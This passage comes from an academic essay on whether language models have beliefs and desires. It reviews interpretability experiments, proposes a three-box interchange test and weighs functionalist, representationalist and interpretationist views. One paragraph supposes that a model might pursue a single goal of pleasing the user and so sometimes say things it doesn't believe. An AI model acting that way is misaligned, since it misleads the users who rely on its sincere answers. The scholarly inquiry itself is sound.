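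### When one character watches another

In the stories about who can observe whom, Bob knows what is in Carla's cup if he can see what she does, so the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied states from stories in which he can see her into stories in which he can't. Copying the states for the sentences about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and everything after it changed the answer from layer 31 onwards. Between those ranges, only copying both together changed it.

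Prakash and colleagues explain the gap with another lookback, in which the network marks the visibility sentence with a label and gives later words a matching copy, so that changing only one of the two breaks the match. I find this part of the evidence weaker. A similar gap could appear if information moved gradually from one place to the other over those layers. The joint copy replaces the state of every word that the visibility sentence could have influenced, so its success fits almost any mechanism. They suspect that this lookback fetches the label of the character being observed, but they present this as speculation.

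They also repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories that does include false beliefs. The layers were similar, with the reference to the answer appearing at layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM lacks the matched stories that most of their experiments need. The subspaces also differed between the two datasets, even where they seemed to carry the same kind of information. This is a difficulty for the view that one kind of state plays the role of belief in every story. But, as with the key and umbrella stories, someone should try copying states between the datasets before concluding that two different kinds of state play that role.

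Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, though only with whole-state patching. The study lacks a competing causal model scored on the same pairs.

### Carla's belief and the network's

When the swap makes Llama-3-70B answer "beer", it changes the network's record of what Carla believes, while the characters' beliefs in the story stay the same. If the network has a belief here, it is that *Carla believes* the cup contains beer. A reader of the story can believe this about Carla without believing that the cup contains beer.

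The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three kinds of prompt. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it to Juniper Lane while she is away. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is a Python program in which a list b is either an independent copy of a list a, so it keeps its old value when a changes, or another name for a, so it changes too.

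They replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models in the lookback study. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mainly responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, while heads in layers 36 to 46 mainly retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads mattered for out-of-date beliefs as for photographs (correlation 0.76) and code (0.87).

A transfer test gives stronger evidence, because overlapping sets of heads can still do different things. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for out-of-date and up-to-date photographs and added it to 22 heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the answers by 23.2 logits towards the other location, compared with 20.9 for the difference from belief stories and 15.6 for the one from code. Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker. The belief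 difference had 68% of the effect of the photograph difference when applied to photographs, and 36% of the effect of the code difference when applied to code.

Because a photograph doesn't believe anything, the variable these heads share is better described as "this representation is out of date" than as "this character has a false belief". Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has belief-specific machinery they didn't find.

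Their control stories, which contain neither a belief nor a photograph, may be more relevant to the network's own beliefs, because its record of where the truck is would be a more natural candidate for its own belief than its record of what Alice thinks. The question in these stories is just where the truck is, and the heads that retrieve the answer are mostly the ones that retrieve answers about Alice (a correlation of 0.91). But these experiments only measure how the network answers a question, and they never require it to find the truck.

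### Could the retrieval scheme play the belief role?

A lookback could be the detailed way in which a network carries out a rule about beliefs, even though no list of platitudes about the mind mentions labels, addresses or pointers. One system can carry out several procedures at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a program that runs Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still.

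To test this, we could define Carla's belief about the cup as the drink the network would reach by following the labels from "Carla" and "cup". This variable depends on both the stored labels and the stored drinks, so an experimenter can change the belief to beer either by relabeling the drinks or by replacing the stored coffee with beer. If the combined variable is real, both changes should have the same effects on all the network's later outputs about Carla.

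The scheme has some of the features of belief. It can take many contents, and its causes include what a character does and, less certainly, what a character sees. The addresses and payloads are also in place before the question appears, so they could affect both an answer about what Carla thinks and a prediction of which container she will reach for. They resemble a belief that someone holds but isn't currently thinking about, and the pointer at the end of the prompt resembles bringing that belief to mind.

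If the proposed visibility lookback is right, then when Bob watches Carla, the network doesn't store a separate record that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. It computes this from Carla's record and the information that Bob can see her. Replacing the coffee in Carla's record would therefore change both characters' beliefs. This is a problem because folk psychology treats the beliefs as separate states, and constructive abstraction requires a separate group of variables for each. An experimenter could still change Bob's belief alone by intervening at the end of a prompt that asks about Bob, but the network doesn't form that state until it processes the question.

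This difficulty wouldn't affect a model's beliefs about its own situation, which involve only one believer. The more serious gap is that CausalToM includes no desires and no actions that depend on them. Since either all the mental terms apply or none do, we can say at most that the scheme might fill part of the role of a belief that the network attributes to someone else.

### Prices and capitals

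Two studies of other tasks come closer to testing the network's own view of a question. The older is the price-comparison study of Alpaca by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, described earlier, which is unusual in scoring four causal models on the same network. The two best-scoring models aren't really rivals, since both contain a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The scores are evidence against the models based on the midpoint and the stored range, which did only a little better than random rotations. The variable for the lower limit could be called a belief about the price, though its only known effect is on a yes-or-no answer and it doesn't combine with anything like a desire.

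*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. A prompt might state that the capital of France is London, then ask for the capital of France. An instruction tells the model either to ignore this context (so the right answer is "Paris") or to rely only on it (so the right answer is "London").

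In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on this task, copying the attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction into a run with the other was enough to reverse the model's choice of source. The answer from the context became probable only after layer 24. As in the lookback study, the network seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer. Minder and colleagues trained a single direction at layer 16 to represent the choice of source. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction to 6 for the context or −6 for stored knowledge. The model gave the right answer at both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no intervention. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary instruction-following model, which had not been trained on the task.

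In the key-and-box model, a state like this would belong to the rule for B, which determines when to trust sight and when to trust hearsay. It controls which source the answer comes from, whatever the topic, so it isn't a belief about France. The answers also may not be sincere. Someone told to answer only from a document that gives London as the capital of France will say so without believing it. An experiment on belief should therefore never tell the network which source to use.

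### Tests on a model's own choices

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text. They trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. We would expect this pattern from an agent that acts sensibly on a false belief.

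The interventions were less encouraging. Arghal and colleagues copied in states from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying states at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers always changed it, but that comes close to showing the model a different maze. The best probe was also non-linear, with 76% accuracy on medium-sized mazes compared with 39% for a linear probe, so a search restricted to rotations might miss the model's map of the maze. Moving the goal wouldn't test desire in any case, because it changes where the agent should believe the goal is but not the instruction to reach it.

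Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also estimated the same model's preferences. They decoded its beliefs about the maze from its activations and inferred how much it values each position from its moves. Then they calculated how much value each move loses compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned in text to 0.27 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less precise.

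These values are a weak stand-in for desires, because they come from the behavior they are meant to explain and predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning (guessing would get 25%). Okcu and colleagues also never swapped a belief or a value on its own. Their interventions on activations targeted the choice of move, and even replacing the whole state of roughly the last 12 words of reasoning produced the intended move only 21% of the time. Replacing the reasoning text itself worked far better, so the text such a model has already written may determine much of what it does.

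Other work tests for desires. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off, and let the model choose between the zones. In seven models, the hidden pattern shifted the choice even when all the visible text was the same. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an activation direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose and can change that choice. A direction found while the model plays its usual assistant character also steers the choices of other characters it plays, including an evil one. So even a real preference may belong to whichever character the model is playing.

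Doering and colleagues' pedestrian network lets an experimenter change a belief and a desire separately, but they built those parts into it, and the network predicts where other agents will go. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that tests belief and desire together, as separate internal states, in a language model making its own choices.

### The missing experiment

The key-and-box design needs a few changes to fill this gap. In the changed version, the model operates a program with three boxes, one holding a key, one holding a coin and one empty. When the model writes the command to open a box, the program actually opens it. The model learns what the boxes hold from the program's display or from another user's message, and its task requires either the key or the coin.

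B now stands for the whole arrangement, which has six possible values, and D for the object the model wants. The rules for the two responses become:

- A = the box where B places the object that D names
- R = the box where B places the key

The 12 combinations of belief and desire give 144 ordered pairs of base and source. The table shows how many of these pairs each kind of site would pass in a test for belief, with both responses scored. The last column covers the 36 pairs in which the desires differ and both objects have moved.

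| The site carries | All pairs (144) | Everything differs (36) |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | 144 | 36 |
| The desire | 18 | 0 |
| Both attitudes | 72 | 0 |
| Only the choice of box | 24 | 0 |
| Only the spoken answer | 48 | 0 |
| Nothing that matters | 36 | 0 |

Thirty wordings of each of the 36 pairs would give 1,080 swaps. If each swap uses fresh stories, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A disturbance that only makes the model name some other box would no longer pass the test.

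To separate the model's belief from its record of someone else's, each story should include Anna, who looked into the boxes before somebody rearranged them. The experimenter adds a third ending that asks where Anna thinks the key is. In the pairs where everything differs, the folk theory predicts:

| What the experimenter swaps | Box the model opens | Where it says the key is | Where it says Anna thinks the key is |
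|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| The model's desire | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The record of Anna's belief | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

The studies above suggest some further requirements:

- **Order of mention.** Some base stories should list the boxes from left to right and their sources from right to left. If the source's key is in the right-hand box, copying that content should send a model that wants the key to the right. Copying the label "first" should send it to the left. If the label wins, the candidate for the belief is the label together with the list it refers to, and the experimenter has to test them as one variable.
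- **Sites.** The search should cover the words that record what is in each box as well as the last word before the endings diverge, since a lookback would use both.
- **Reasoning.** The model should first respond without writing any reasoning. In a second version, the experimenter makes the swap before the reasoning starts and lets the model write it afresh. Otherwise the old text could restore the old belief.
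- **Desires that nobody assigned.** An errand is an instruction, and obeying it may not involve wanting anything. In another version, the boxes hold two tasks, one of which the model reliably prefers when it has a free choice. The belief subspace found with the errands should work here without retraining. For the source of a different desire, the experimenter can use a character with the opposite preference.

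Partial failures would also be informative. If swapping the belief changes the model's answers about the key but not which box it opens, the state contributes to the model's answers without guiding its actions. If the swap also changes the model's answers about Anna, it has probably altered a general record of the boxes that the network uses for every believer.

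## What a passed test would show about belief and desire

If the three-box experiment succeeds, one subspace of a language model's activations will have passed every check for the model's belief about where the objects are, and another every check for its desire for the key or the coin. That would establish what causes those states and what they cause. Whether they are a belief and a desire depends on what beliefs and desires are, and philosophers disagree about that.

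### If belief is whatever plays the role

On Lewis's view, a passed test would complete the argument for identifying the network's internal states with beliefs, provided that the tested platitudes are the ones that define belief. A functionalist could accept the experiment and still object that the causal model left out one of the defining platitudes.

Stephen Stich's *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* describes Mrs. T, who as a young woman was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. She gradually lost her memory in old age. Near the end she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, whether McKinley was dead, or what dying was. Almost everyone Stich asked denied that she still believed McKinley was assassinated. Yet if she had lost only memories, the state behind her answer could have kept all its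 causal powers, since it would have interacted with her lost beliefs as before if they had returned. Stich concludes that we ordinarily judge whether someone has a belief by their related beliefs as well as by what the belief could cause.

A small network trained only on key-and-box stories would have even fewer related beliefs than Mrs. T. It could pass every check even if it connected keys only to boxes and errands. A language model probably has many of the related beliefs, and an experimenter can check by adding more endings to the stories. For example, after copying in the belief that the key is on the right, the experimenter could ask whether the key would leave the room if somebody carried off the right-hand box. The answer should change from no to yes. Functionalists can also add a platitude that believers understand what they believe well enough to draw such conclusions. Stich himself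 warns that intuitions about cases hardly ever defeat a theory on their own.

Other philosophers would require more than satisfying additional platitudes. Psychofunctionalists could object that the network plays the folk role in a way quite unlike human cognition. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a network with only the right behavior and reasoning would be a borderline believer. The hedonic theory of desire is stricter, because it says that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't tie belief and desire to consciousness in this way. They think we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

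The result about desire also faces an objection that doesn't depend on consciousness. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw, though he didn't care about hearing anything. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such a disposition from genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to something only when the disposition comes from reasoning about its basic goals. To meet that standard, the experimenter would have to show that the model's desire for the key comes from its goal of getting through the door, for example by changing that goal and checking that the desire for the key changes too.

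### Which kind a network belongs to

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis imagined a man whose pain makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. He also imagined a Martian who reacts to pain as we do, but whose pain consists of cavities inflating in its feet. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, so he proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that typically plays the pain role in creatures of its kind.

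He extended this to belief and desire in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), comparing them to the states of a mass-produced calculator. A hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. It still counts as having that number in register 17 in a defective calculator, where it has different effects.

The comparison suits language models well, because a company can run thousands of copies with the same weights. A damaged copy could still be in the state that is the belief, even if it then opened the wrong box. IIA is also a statistic about many runs, so it measures what a state typically does. But the experimenter has to decide which runs to include, and there are several candidates:

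| Candidate kind | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of one set of weights | One alignment map covers every run | The model may play very different characters |
| All models with similar training | It is the nearest thing to a species | The same direction can mean different things in different networks |
| Runs in which the model plays one character | Behavior is more consistent | It is unclear where one character ends and another begins |
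| One conversation | Each conversation may involve a separate agent | What is typical depends on how the conversation might have gone |

The best default is to treat each set of weights as its own kind. Lewis conceded that people's brains might differ so much that a person's kind would contain only that person and the ways he might have been. Separately trained networks may well differ this much, since training usually starts from different random weights. A network's runs on other prompts then count as the ways it might have been.

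The choice of kind can change the verdict. Suppose the belief direction plays its role in 95% of runs where the model is its usual assistant character, but in only 40% of runs where it plays a fictional robot. If the kind is all runs and most of them involve the assistant, the robot has beliefs that often fail to play their role, but if the kind is only the robot's runs, the direction probably isn't its belief. Lewis accepted that attitudes are indeterminate when it is unclear which kind counts and the choice matters. We could then ascribe only the attitudes found in every eligible interpretation or, "more daringly", every attitude found in any of them.

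Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* that this indeterminacy is far worse than Lewis thought. One individual hardly affects the statistics of a large population, so an interpretation could assign that individual any consistent set of beliefs and desires and still fit the population as well as any other. Likewise, over a million runs, an alignment map that swapped "left" and "right" in a single run would score almost the same as one that didn't. A linear map prevents this because it has to treat a given internal state the same way in every run.

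### If belief is a kind of representation

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. The swaps test the causal role. Harding's three conditions for representation, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, are information, use and possible misrepresentation. A belief subspace that passed every check would meet the first two, because its value would depend on what the model saw and heard, and changing that value would change both the box the model opens and its answer.

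Misrepresentation is more complicated. An experimenter can make the state wrong by copying "right" into a run where the key is on the left, but this is an error that the network didn't make by itself. Suppose instead that the model misunderstands double negatives. When it reads "It isn't true that the key isn't on the right", it stores "left", opens the left box and says that the key is there. We can describe the model with either of two rules:

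- It believes what it hears. This rule fits, say, 98% of the stories.
- It believes what it hears, except after a double negative, when it believes the opposite. This rule fits every story.

Storing "left" after this sentence is not a mistake under the longer rule. We can call it an error only if we prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate rule, as with the network that treated one mismatched pair as matched.

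Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons for such a preference. The larger system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simpler model describes the behavior the system tends toward. Simpler models may also be more useful for prediction in general. The second reason doesn't help in this example, since the longer rule also predicts how the model will respond to new double negatives. An experimenter could test the first by letting the model open the box and find no key, then checking whether it tries the other box and reads later double negatives correctly.

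A lie seems to produce a false belief without this problem. If somebody tells the model that the key is on the right when it is on the left, the rule "it believes what it hears" holds exactly, and the belief is false. This assumes that the state is about the key, since a state about what the speaker claimed would be correct. The way the model uses the state is a reason to think it is about the key, because opening the right-hand box achieves the model's aim only if the key is there.

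Meeting conditions like Harding's makes a state a representation but not necessarily a belief. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representing a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behavior that survives small changes in circumstances.
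- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Yetman leaves open whether such representations are beliefs, and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that AI researchers call almost any causal step between input and output a representation. The test for belief is stricter, because a state that stored only the choice of box would fail it, even though it could meet all four conditions as a representation of the box the model is about to open.

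Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to decide whether language models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have only limited evidence about how it behaves. They mention that a believer might need to mark claims internally as true or false and use those marks when choosing what to say, a requirement the key-and-box test doesn't cover. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this.

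### If belief is a pattern in behavior

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson ascribe attitudes on the basis of behavior. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. The system doesn't need a neuron or other internal part corresponding to each belief.

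On this view, failing the test wouldn't show that a network has no beliefs. The network that stores the key's location but never uses it fails the test, but it behaves like a believer in every story, so an interpretationist could say that it believes the key is on the right. Lewis would at least deny that the stored location is the belief. He too looked for the interpretation that best fits a whole kind of creature, but he thought it should identify at least some attitudes with physical states.

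Dennett holds that attitudes are real only when they explain a system better than we could by treating it as a physical object or an artifact. This is his reply to the objection that interpretationism makes believers of thermometers, since we can explain a thermometer by saying that it believes the room is warm. For language models, the rival explanation is that they are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this explanation does not easily account for cases where a model invents a new name for a new thing, because no earlier text used the name that way. If the model has intentions, the name can refer to the new thing just as a person's would.

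Interpretationists need the model's behavior to make sense as a whole, but a small change in a prompt can produce quite different behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so the agent that plays chess with a user and the one that writes a poem needn't share any goals. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all its behavior, including sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

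A belief direction that had passed the test would help decide between these replies. If the model answers "right" to one wording of a question and "left" to another, the experimenter can read the value along the direction in both runs without intervening. If the value is "right" both times, the model probably has a stable belief that it doesn't always report. If the value changes with the wording, the belief itself is unstable. An interpretationist could accept this as evidence about how the model would behave in other situations, without accepting that the direction *is* the belief.

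### The argument from distributed networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether memory works that way. According to them, folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states with contents, each of which can have effects while others have none. They called this assumption propositional modularity.

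According to folk psychology, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes there is normally a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

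Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly classified a new sentence, "Cats have legs", as true. But they could find no part of the network that stored any one sentence. Each judgment depended on many weights, each of which contributed to many other judgments. They concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs had caused a particular answer. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part of the difference stored the new sentence.

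They conceded that such a network might store its sentences separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. Finding a subspace that passed the test would be such a discovery. The subspace could be spread over thousands of neurons and still let an experimenter change the model's belief without changing its desire. So the fact that information is distributed doesn't show that it is inseparable.

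The result would also weaken two other parts of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues claimed that networks that store "Dogs have fur" share nothing relevant that we can describe in terms of weights and units. But two networks can implement the same causal model under different alignment maps, and functionalists always expected different states to occupy the same role in different systems. The argument is also restricted to networks that compete with folk psychology as theories of the mind, so it wouldn't apply to a network that implements the folk theory.

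Even so, a subspace for a belief variable isn't a separate state for each proposition. The variable for the key's location has one value at a time, so changing it from "left" to "right" replaces one belief with another. By contrast, Clouseau holds his beliefs about the hotel and the train at the same time, and either can have effects without the other. An experimenter could give a language model Clouseau's story and look for a separate subspace for each belief.

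Simply changing one belief isn't enough, because an idle belief may step in when the other is gone. The experimenter also has to freeze the states that come between the other belief and the conclusion. If the model had used only its belief about the hotel, the results should be:

| Intervention | Does the model still conclude that the butler is lying? |
|---|---|
| Change the hotel belief to "open" | Perhaps, because the train belief may take over |
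| Change the hotel belief to "open" and freeze the steps from the train belief | No |
| Change the train belief to "running" and freeze the steps from the hotel belief | Yes |

This part of Ramsey and colleagues' argument would still hold if the model has no separate steps to freeze, or if changing one belief always disturbs the other.

When critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation, Ramsey and colleagues raised two objections. The first was that most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing something. The second was that a network has only one pattern at a time, so it could not hold many beliefs at once. The second objection has less force against a modern language model, which keeps separate states for every word of a conversation and so can hold many facts at once. The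 first still applies, because those states disappear when the conversation ends.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights hold its standing representations, while its activations hold the ones it is currently using. They use this distinction to answer Grace Helton, who argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. Activations change when a prompt provides new evidence, even though the weights don't. A successful interchange intervention on activations is therefore evidence only about current, changeable beliefs. Testing for a lasting belief about kangaroos would require a similar intervention on the weights, and a successful fact edit wouldn't be enough.

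### When the beliefs are written down

Language agents, such as those in the simulated town of Smallville, easily meet the requirement for separate beliefs. Someone can delete one sentence from an agent's memory file without changing the rest, and can check the program's records to see which sentences the agent used for a particular plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Lewis's functionalism implies fairly directly that such agents can have beliefs and desires, since their designers made the sentences work as folk psychology describes. The agents also satisfy Fodor's conditions, because the sentences have meanings and affect behavior, and the generalizations of common sense are largely true of them. In Fodor's terms, the agents' language of thought is English.

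In this case the believer is the whole agent, including the file and the program. The agent could have beliefs even if the language model failed every test on its activations. Suppose the file records that the key is in the left-hand box, but the language model misreads the sentence and the agent opens the right-hand box. If sentences in the file typically guide the agent correctly, Lewis would say that the agent believes the key is in the left-hand box and has made a slip. A belief subspace inside the language model might also be only a temporary copy of the file's content, much as the later site in a relay receives its content from the earlier one.

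An experimenter can run an interchange intervention on an agent's memory file by replacing a sentence with one from another agent's file, without searching for a rotation. But several sentences may together occupy the role of a single belief. Each agent writes its conclusions and plans back into its file, so a belief about the date of a party may also appear in an invitation or a schedule. The experimenter has to change all of these together, or the agent may keep acting on the old date.

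Many coding agents also list the steps of a plan and then carry them out. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as evidence that such agents have intentions, but they note that the user sets the goal and that each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones. An agent could also write a plan and ignore it. To test for this, the experimenter can replace one step with another that serves the user's goal equally well. If the agent carries out the new step, the written plan is guiding its actions. If it carries out the old one, the guiding state is elsewhere, perhaps in the language model's activations or in an earlier part of the text.
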